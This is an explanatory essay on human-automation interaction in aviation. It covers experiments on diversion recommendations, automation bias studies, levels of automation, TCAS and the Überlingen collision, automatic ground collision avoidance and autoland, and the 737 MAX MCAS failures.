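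In the last of three scenarios, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternate. But all the other flights to Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover filled up. The system did not factor in traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table, and they told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of room.

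| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover and gave traffic as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 | 5 |

Pilots given recommendations were six times as likely as those given only the table to choose Hanover without considering traffic. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39, so the results are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a very large one. The ratio was four for continuous hints (0.56 to 28) and three for the combination (0.39 to 23), and either could easily be due to chance.

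Zhang and colleagues compared each version with the plain table, and the result for recommendations is fair evidence that they led pilots to overlook traffic. A designer choosing between recommending and informing needs to compare those two versions with each other, and there the difference was six pilots against four. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 60% of the time, so the experiment gives hardly any evidence that hints are safer than recommendations.

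The table-only group may also look more alert than it was. Seven of its pilots avoided Hanover, but two of them favoured Berlin for reasons other than traffic. The other five cited traffic, the same number as in the group with both hints and recommendations.

The hints were also biased. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although pilots considered them safe. Pilots with the plain table mentioned the wet runways briefly or not at all, and seven of the eight chose Berlin. Many pilots who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, and one said they had made him look at Hanover even though he knew the runways were fine. A designer who decides what to colour red is already recommending something, so a status display is not entirely neutral.

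Zhang and colleagues explain the results by the direction in which pilots reason. Pilots reason forward when they work from the situation towards a choice, and backward when they start from a recommended choice and look for reasons to accept or reject it. Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the recommendations and thought for themselves. This fits what happened with the route planner. But pilots who ignore a recommendation may be more independent thinkers anyway, and three pilots are too few to tell.

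### Whether recommendations save time

In the first scenario, an engine fails during the climb out of Geneva. Compared with pilots who had only the table, those with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner (95% interval −4 to 174), those with hints 99 seconds sooner (10 to 188) and those with both 119 seconds sooner (30 to 208). The intervals are again wide, and the three versions with hints or recommendations did not differ reliably from one another.

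In the second scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although the interval (−6 to 170 seconds) just includes zero. In the Hamburg closure scenario, which was not urgent, all four groups took about the same time to decide.

Recommendations alone were no faster than hints, which is surprising because saving time is one of the main reasons to give a recommendation. Zhang and colleagues explain that pilots who saw only a recommendation had to start checking it when the emergency began. Pilots with hints had already been studying the airports, and many had a plan. If a recommendation then agreed with their plan, they could act on it at once.

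The explanation is convincing, but it suggests that timing matters more than the type of help. Pilots could use the two versions with hints during normal flight, but the other two became available only in the emergency, when the researchers started the clock. Some of the time saved may come from seeing the table earlier, and a fairer test would give all the pilots the plain table from takeoff. Airlines can use the result either way, because crews have much more time to compare airports during a quiet cruise than after an engine failure.

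In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several sources. Seventeen liked the recommendations or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Few asked how the system worked. More wanted to know what it had taken into account, for example whether the fuel shown on arrival included the final reserve. A pilot needs that information to notice that the system has left out traffic.

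### Advice that leaves room for judgement

The break-even calculation works only if there is a right answer, and many cockpit decisions don't have one. In Layton and colleagues' fourth problem, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans faced an isolated storm near Dallas. Passing to the north was three minutes quicker and saved 368 pounds of fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Which version of the route planner they used made no clear difference to their choice. They disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth the extra time and fuel, much as airline pilots disagreed about taking off with possible windshear.

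A machine that recommended the northern route would have decided for the crew which side of the storm to take, probably without showing them that there was a choice. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should instead show the best route on each side of a storm. Pilots would benefit from its search, and because they would have to choose, they might look at the weather closely enough to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The researchers warn that pilots might still consider only the routes the computer offered and miss a better one. The experiment did not test this design, so it does not show how well the design would work.

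Some pilots in the Hanover experiment wanted the machine to hold back its recommendation until they had made up their own minds. One compared this to a good captain asking for the first officer's opinion before giving his own, since a first officer who has heard the captain's choice will probably agree with it. But an overloaded crew most needs a recommendation while it is still deciding, and under this approach it would get none until afterwards. Continuous hints during the cruise would partly make up for this.

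Letting pilots change the machine's criteria may also help. Some pilots who disagreed with a recommendation relaxed a criterion they thought unimportant, to see whether their favourite would move up the list. When it did, they took this as confirmation, which is a little worrying, because they had changed the criteria until they got the result they wanted. But one pilot reconsidered when he couldn't get his favourite to the top.

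Together, the experiments support having the machine recommend a choice when the answer is fixed in advance, the machine has the facts it needs and the crew has little time. At Little Rock, for example, American had already set the crosswind limit, and a machine could have applied it with little risk of error. For a diversion, where the best airport depends on things like traffic that may not be in any database, the machine should gather the facts early, show several options and make clear what it has left out.

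### Language-model assistants

The planners in these experiments were limited to what their designers had listed. Assistants built on large language models can use a much wider range of information, including manuals, weather reports and a pilot's own questions. LeRAAT (2025), a research tool from Stanford University, connects a language model to a flight simulator. It combines live flight data and the weather with relevant passages from aircraft manuals and regulations to recommend what to do. In the terms used here it is mainly a command display, although it can draw on the procedures behind its advice.

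AdaptiveCoPilot (2025) guides pilots through preflight tasks. It estimates a pilot's mental effort from sensors that measure blood oxygen in the brain, and adjusts the amount and form of its guidance accordingly. In a virtual cockpit, eight licensed pilots finished their tasks sooner with it and spent more time at a suitable level of mental effort. But preflight tasks follow known steps, so we can infer little from this study about what pilots would do if the assistant gave them poor advice about a diversion.

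The US Air Force and Stanford have examined the question in military flying, in a trial with 24 test-pilot students. A trial of that size can detect only large effects on rare mistakes. If 12 students flew with an assistant and 12 without, and one student in one group and six in the other overlooked a crucial fact, the difference would still not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The comparison would be more sensitive if each student flew both with and without the assistant.

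A language model might well have accounted for the traffic at Hanover, since it can use general knowledge about what happens when a large airport closes. In that sense it should be less brittle than a formula with fixed criteria. But a pilot can't easily tell what a fluent paragraph of advice leaves out, whereas the pilots in the Hanover experiment could check the table's columns and find that traffic was missing.

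The same assistant can also either recommend or inform, depending on what the pilot asks. He can ask for a recommendation ("Where should I divert?") or keep the choice himself and ask the machine to look for gaps in his plan ("What have I overlooked at Hanover?"). The pilot therefore makes part of the designer's decision, and a busy pilot will probably ask the first question because it takes less effort. A designer could allow for this by having the assistant list the main options and the facts it lacks before it names an airport, and could test that design on the Hamburg closure by again counting how many pilots think of the traffic.

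## Can people catch the machine's mistakes?

The pilots in the Hanover experiment could reject the tablet's recommendation, but that safeguard works only if people notice the machine's mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that relying too heavily on AI systems has already led to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

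Automation bias occurs when a person relies on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information himself. It leads to omission errors, in which he misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which he follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

### What an automatic monitor does to vigilance

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment on whether people watch less carefully when an automated system is monitoring too. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to track a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and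 told them what to do. Skitka told those students that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

In a test with 100 events, some students had an automated monitor and others did not. The monitor failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students followed the wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the correct reading was on the screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

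Yet the students with the monitor did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The "about 6" is that group's total minus the other two figures.

| Events | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the monitor announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which its instruction was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

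With the monitor, the students gave about 11.2 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6.2 fewer when the monitor failed. This net gain of about 5 correct responses favours installing the monitor. However, the students corrected fewer than half of its 12 failures, which matters if they are expected to catch its mistakes.

A designer also has to ask how much each error costs. Suppose that an error on one of the monitor's 12 failures does k times as much harm as an error on any other event. The monitor then does more harm than good if:

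6.2 × k > 11.2, or k > 1.8

That could easily be true of a brittle aid in a cockpit.

Based on the same figures, the monitor would have to be right about 80% of the time to be worth having, assuming all errors were equally serious and the students' habits didn't change. It was right 88% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, published in 2025, cites work by Wickens and Dixon that puts the threshold a little lower, at 70–75%.

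The students underrated the monitor, so overrating it was not why they followed it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underrated its instructions by a similar amount. Students who felt that the monitor had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. In Skitka's table, students who thought the monitor gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, as one would expect, though she writes that those who thought it most reliable made the fewest.

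### Pilots and a false engine fire

Pilots have more reason to be careful than students earning course credit do. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study of professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Aviation Today describes one event from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco, in which the alerting screen showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indications of an engine fire were available.

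Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They had broken a standard they accepted themselves, so the case is less open to the hindsight objection than most accidents are, although they stated the standard only afterwards.

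Some pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several of the other fire indications, none of which had been present. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience may encourage it, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. This is worrying for anyone who relies on pilots' reports to find out whether they check their machines, because a pilot who sincerely remembers checking won't report his failure to check or learn from it.

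An earlier simulation shows how a small change in equipment can affect whether crews look at their instruments. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones during an engine problem. Crews had to decide which of two engines was more badly damaged. According to Skitka, the automated indications pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments pointed to the other. Aviation Today reports, apparently from this experiment, that 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. Those percentages could come from as few as four crews in each group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

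The gap probably arises because a crew with a paper checklist has to look at an instrument to complete an item, and may notice that something doesn't fit. If the checklist has already marked the item as complete, the crew has no need to look. The 1992 paper also concluded that asking crews to carry out the steps from memory discourages them from gathering information, so the problem can arise whenever a crew is able to act without looking, even if no computer is involved.

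### Complacency and bias as matters of attention

A person who follows wrong advice may have seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or may never have looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. The versions differed in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and in the distance to the nearest airport.

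Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Most students went with whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car with an oil warning gave an average of −0.01. Students as a group didn't favour the computer when both sources were equally easy to see. This suggests that the students in the flight experiment followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges. But the scenarios were much easier than flying, because the students had nothing else to do and knew exactly how reliable each source was.

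In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued more generally that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide their attention. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than it needs, and researchers had usually studied it separately from automation bias. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling. The machine is usually right, so nothing goes wrong and he checks even less. In their account, a person can also look at information without taking it in. A pilot who believes that an engine is on fire might glance at a normal temperature reading and not register that it is normal.

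This explains why experts can miss the machine's errors too, since their attention is also limited. It also explains why experience with a good machine can make people worse at catching its errors. Because the machine is usually right, they come to trust it too much, just as a captain underestimates the danger of windshear after a run of safe landings.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the two problems separately in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* by comparing wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, with missing advice, which exposes complacency. They examined the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. Those conditions are closer to airline flying than the ones in Skitka's study, where the monitor failed 12 times in little more than an hour.

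Attention alone may not be enough if the machine's state is hard to read. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. Investigators believe the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3°, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their setting, "−33", meant 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3° is about 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft was descending roughly four times as fast as they intended. The autopilot was working normally, and a quick look at the setting would have reassured the pilots. To catch the error, they had to compare the setting with the mode or the rate of descent. Mosier argues that pilots in modern cockpits need to make this kind of deliberate comparison, but that the simple, pictorial displays encourage them to rely on a quick impression.

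Time pressure makes such comparisons less likely. In a 2007 experiment by Mosier and others, pilots who saw conflicting information took longer and double-checked more. When they had to hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

Air traffic controllers have a related problem in digital towers, where screens give them more to watch. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) use eye movements to identify warnings that controllers have missed. If such measurements prove reliable in practice, a system could repeat the missed warnings.

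### Second crew members, training and accountability

In Skitka's study of 144 students, having a second crew member made no significant difference to how often they missed events that the machine failed to announce or followed its wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 in pairs, using the same kind of monitor as before. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31%, and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of the events independently, both would miss only about 10%.

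One reason may be that people often make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. But the co-pilots in her study also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties. A co-pilot who only had to monitor might do better. A parallel NASA study found the same errors in two-pilot crews, but had no solo pilots to compare them with.

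Skitka also varied the instructions, telling some students that they could check the monitor against the gauges, telling others that they must, and teaching a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the monitor.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
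| Must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about the two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Students who were taught about the errors did better at catching wrong instructions, though they still followed 43% of them. The teaching did not reduce omission errors, which makes sense because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no reminder to look when the machine gives no alert. An order to check had no reliable effect. Neither did the "Verify" prompt, perhaps because people soon ignore a word that appears every time.

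Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may cause pilots to check, or careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Either way, an airline can't assume that telling pilots they will have to answer for mistakes will make them feel accountable.

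Another approach is to give people enough to do that they stay alert. In *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025) added fictional flights to the traffic participants were supervising. Participants reported better concentration and less boredom, but some found the fictional flights distracting. Badea and colleagues recommend testing the idea on professional controllers and over a longer period.

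A designer could also show people the evidence behind the machine's action. In a recent air traffic control simulation, researchers gave 192 people one or both of two aids, one that highlighted aircraft on conflicting paths and another that resolved the conflicts automatically. When the resolving aid failed, people who also had working highlights noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those without highlights, and fewer of them missed the failure. When the highlights failed too, more people missed it than among those who had never had highlights. The worst results came from people who had only the highlights and resolved conflicts themselves, which suggests that supplying information is not always safer than taking over the task. They seem to have relied on the highlights to guide where they looked, much as the red marks drew pilots towards Hanover.

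People may also resist wrong advice better if they decide for themselves first. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, then saw advice from an AI system and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates are far below the 65% in Skitka's first experiment. Deciding first probably helped, but it can't explain the whole difference because the tasks were different. It also can't prevent omission errors, because in those cases the machine gives no advice that could be withheld until the person has decided.

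### Experts doing their own work

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no sign of it in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and three other studies of experts doing realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

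That is a fair criticism of Skitka's experiments, but it doesn't explain the engine fire study, in which nearly all the participants were experts who made the error while doing something very close to their own jobs. The fire message was alarming and seemed to call for quick action, while experts in other fields often have longer to consider a system's recommendations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias still occurs with newer AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

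Recent aviation research has not settled how today's crews behave. Many studies still use students, including *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, in which 204 undergraduates supervised simulated air traffic. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Centre had 21 commercial pilots fly three phases of flight with and without an AI assistant, while eye trackers recorded where they looked. According to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, the results should help show how far such an assistant can support a pilot flying alone. The article describes measures of trust, workload and attention but mentions no deliberately wrong advice, without which the trial can't show whether the pilots would catch a mistake.

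### When relying on the machine is reasonable

So far "bias" has meant that people check a machine too little, but nobody can check everything. If a machine is almost always right, a pilot may do better to focus on something else. A fair assessment would compare the errors the pilot and machine make together with the errors either would make alone.

Suppose that a machine misses one engine fault in 1,000. Borrowing the rates from Skitka's first experiment, suppose also that a person watching alone misses 3% of faults, and that a person who relies on the machine misses 41% of the faults that it fails to announce. Out of 100,000 faults, the numbers missed are:

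Person alone: 100,000 × 3% = 3,000

Machine alone: 100,000 × 0.1% = 100

Machine and a person who relies on it: 100 × 41% = 41

Machine and a person as alert as if he were alone: 100 × 3% = 3

A person who relies on the machine is about 14 times worse at catching its misses than an alert person would be. Even so, he and the machine together miss only about 1/73 as many faults as he would alone, so removing the machine to restore his vigilance would lead to far more missed faults. Keeping him fully alert would prevent another 38 misses, but he would have to watch through 1,000 faults for each one the machine missed, which would take attention from his other work.

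The calculation assumes that a person can spot the faults the machine misses as easily as any others. They may be harder to spot, because pilots may never have practised handling a fault that the machine's designers didn't foresee. The calculation also leaves out commission errors, which a person would not make without the machine. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, from Ohio State University, therefore argues for testing people and algorithms together, with good, mediocre and poor advice. The university's researchers did this with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses who were monitoring patients remotely.

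People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of a cockpit traffic display, student pilots complied less as the display gave more false alerts, and did better at the flying task they were performing at the same time. This was sensible, but a pilot who has learned to ignore an alert may ignore a real one. Making an alert more sensitive reduces misses but usually produces more false alerts. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) examines how the type of error an aid tends to make affects people's trust and reliance in a simulated drone task.

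Whether a pilot should check a particular warning depends on what the check costs. It is worthwhile if:

chance that the warning is false × chance that the check reveals this × harm avoided > harm caused by the delay

If nine out of ten fire messages were real, shutting down the engine would be a reasonable response for a pilot with no other information, because an engine fire can be worse than losing a healthy engine. But the pilots in the simulator had five other indications, and their mistake was skipping a check that would have taken only a few seconds in cruising flight. After a stall warning close to the ground, the same delay could do more harm than the check would prevent.

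## Who should have the final say when time is short?

A pilot 20 seconds from a collision can check very little. If a machine can work out what to do sooner than the pilot and is nearly always right, there is a good case for letting it decide, and some aircraft systems already do. A rule that lets the captain overrule the machine gives the captain no real authority without the time and information to judge the machine's decision.

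### Fitts's list

Designers have argued since at least 1951 about function allocation, the division of a task between person and machine. That year Paul Fitts, who had studied cockpit errors with Jones, edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what each does better. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once.

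Under the list, a computer would calculate the fuel needed to reach each airport in a diversion, and the captain would decide whether a maintenance hangar matters more than onward connections. That division is still sensible, but some entries on the list are outdated. For example, a computer can now find the relevant passage of a manual faster than a captain can remember it.

Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963 that the list treats people and machines as rivals for the same job, when they are better seen as complementary. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers tend to automate what they can, leaving people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then gets the hardest part of the job and little practice at it. Sidney Dekker and David Woods added in 2002 that a machine creates new work, such as finding out what it is doing, which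 the Airbus crew near Strasbourg failed to do.

The list also omits the time a decision takes. A captain may judge a threatening aircraft better than a computer does, but his judgement is no use if he needs ten seconds and has only five.

### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed scheme that divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing and acting, they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

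The stages fit Orasanu and Martin's account of decision errors fairly well. Gathering and analysing information correspond to situation assessment, and selecting an action corresponds to choosing a course of action. Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to ask first how a proposed level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the machine was and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

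In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found, as expected, that more automation helped people when it worked and hurt them when it failed. The harm grew most when the machine moved from analysing information to choosing an action. But in 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported no such trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator, so it may be weaker among experts doing their usual work.

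Other critics object to the levels themselves. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board recommended that the military stop using them, partly because they focus on the machine rather than on how it and the person work together. For example, a five-second chance to object at level 6 is a safeguard only if the pilot can judge the action in that time.

CSET describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq in 2003. Two of them involved coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of the incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so even though the system had misidentified the target. The Army had trained its operators to react quickly and trust the system.

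### Commands that pilots must follow

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, is the clearest case of a machine with authority over an airline crew. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and first warns the crew of traffic. If a collision still threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The machine does nearly all the gathering, analysing and choosing, and in most aircraft the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

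On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, and from Learmount at FlightGlobal.

| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | | The controller told the crew to descend quickly |
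| 36 | TCAS commanded a descent, and the captain began one about two seconds later | TCAS commanded a climb, but the crew continued to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS commanded a faster descent | |
| 13 | The crew told the controller about the TCAS descent | |
| 8 | | TCAS commanded a faster climb |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that all 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the 757 died. In the BFU transcript, someone in the Tupolev cockpit remarks that the system "says 'climb'", and someone says that the controller "is guiding us down".

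Either instruction would probably have worked if both crews had acted on the same one. If the 757 had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller, who was covering the airspace alone while his colleague rested, noticed the conflict too late and did not know what TCAS had commanded. The investigators also blamed the rules for using TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's choice is therefore easier to understand, since they had received opposite instructions and nobody had settled beforehand which took priority.

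IATA, the airlines' association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, now tell pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and to inform the controller (*Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*).

But pilots often don't fly the advisory correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, reports that crews in this study followed only 38% of the advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

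Judging the pilots by the 38% figure is slightly unfair. TCAS allows a crew five seconds to respond, and a level aircraft then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, so even a textbook response would just miss the target at eight seconds. Compliance improved markedly by 12 seconds, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. The vertical gap between the aircraft grew when crews followed the advisory and tended to shrink when they didn't.

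Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why crews failed to comply. In a EUROCONTROL and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, respondents said they had not followed 15% of advisories, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Naturalistic researchers might defend a pilot who relies on what he sees, but the pilots' federation IFALPA, quoted by FlightGlobal, warns that the aircraft seen through the window may not be the one on the display.

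Pilots also get little practice at responding to advisories. The radar data covered about nine million flight hours and 1,256 first advisories, or one for every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year in that airspace would receive one about every nine years. Expert intuition has little chance to develop at that rate, but simulator training can help. Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* that a training programme was effective.

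Another remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR JU, proposed extending this existing Airbus function to all aircraft with TCAS. In modelling for SESAR JU, automatic response improved safety significantly if it began within four seconds. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, it increased the share of advisories that crews followed completely. But it greatly reduced the time in compliance during one unusual manoeuvre, a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Designers therefore still have to test the difficult cases separately.

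### Machines that take control

Some systems act without waiting for the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

By early 2019 the system's developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. In one case, in 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. It is not certain that every one of those pilots would have crashed without the system, but the student's case is convincing.

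The designers ranked avoiding a crash below not causing harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have pulled up already. By then there is little dispute about who should have control, because hardly any pilot wants to fly into the ground. A system that intervened ten seconds earlier would prevent few additional crashes and regularly interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

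Emergency automatic landing takes control for much longer. Garmin's system, certified for some small aircraft since 2020, chooses an airport, sends controllers automated messages about what it is doing, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. In December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure, which Garmin described as its first complete use in a real emergency. The operator said that both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system in control.

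One landing shows that the system can work, but gives almost no evidence of how often it would fail. The failure rate hardly matters to a passenger beside an unconscious pilot, because even a system that crashed one time in ten would be far safer than a passenger who has never flown a plane. A healthy pilot should not let such a system land on an ordinary day, because the pilot would be far less likely to crash.

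### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers also divide authority between pilots and computers in normal flight. In an Airbus with computerised flight controls, "hard" limits normally prevent the pilot from overstressing the aircraft or losing control of it. Boeing uses "soft" limits, which warn or resist the pilot but let the pilot override them. CSET points out that both makers' aircraft have good safety records. The records can't show which approach is better, because the aircraft also differ in age, airline and route.

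Hard limits work well when a pilot pulls too hard in a panic, but they depend on good data. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The flight control computers pitched the nose down twice in response to a danger that did not exist, and more than 100 people on board were injured. The pilots could not immediately overrule the computers, but they recovered the aircraft and landed safely.

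In 2009, ice on the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, made the readings inconsistent, and the autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft also lost its usual protection against stalling. The crew stalled it while dealing with many alerts, and all 228 people on board died. CSET reports a concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on them. When a protection shuts off because its data fail, pilots have to fly without it at a bad moment, after having had little reason to practise doing so.

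### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing departed from its philosophy with the 737 MAX. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. False readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. It repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crews tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

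Pilots could stop MCAS with switches, so in principle they had the final say. Boeing's safety case assumed they would recognise the fault and respond correctly in about four seconds. A US congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Those few seconds mattered. In each activation MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees:

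After 4 seconds: 4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

After 10 seconds: the full 2.5 degrees

Boeing had also told pilots little about the system. The same sensor fault set off other alarms, which Boeing had not reproduced when it tested pilots' reactions. CSET quotes the NTSB's finding that pilots on the two accident flights, and on an earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

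Boeing let the software act on readings from one sensor that could fail, and relied on pilots who barely knew about the software to notice its mistakes within seconds. Blaming the crashes on slow pilots would repeat the mistake of the investigators who blamed crews for pulling the wrong lever. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column.

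### What unions, developers and regulators want

Pilots' unions want machines to support two pilots, not replace either. Jason Ambrosi heads the Air Line Pilots Association, a union of over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots. In CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, he calls two well-trained, rested pilots the most important safety feature on every airline flight and says technology will never be a substitute for them. This position is compatible with IFALPA's insistence that pilots always obey TCAS, because obeying a narrow command for half a minute is very different from leaving the cockpit. Ambrosi's claim that technology will never replace pilots is harder to defend, since no present evidence can show what future machines will be unable to do.

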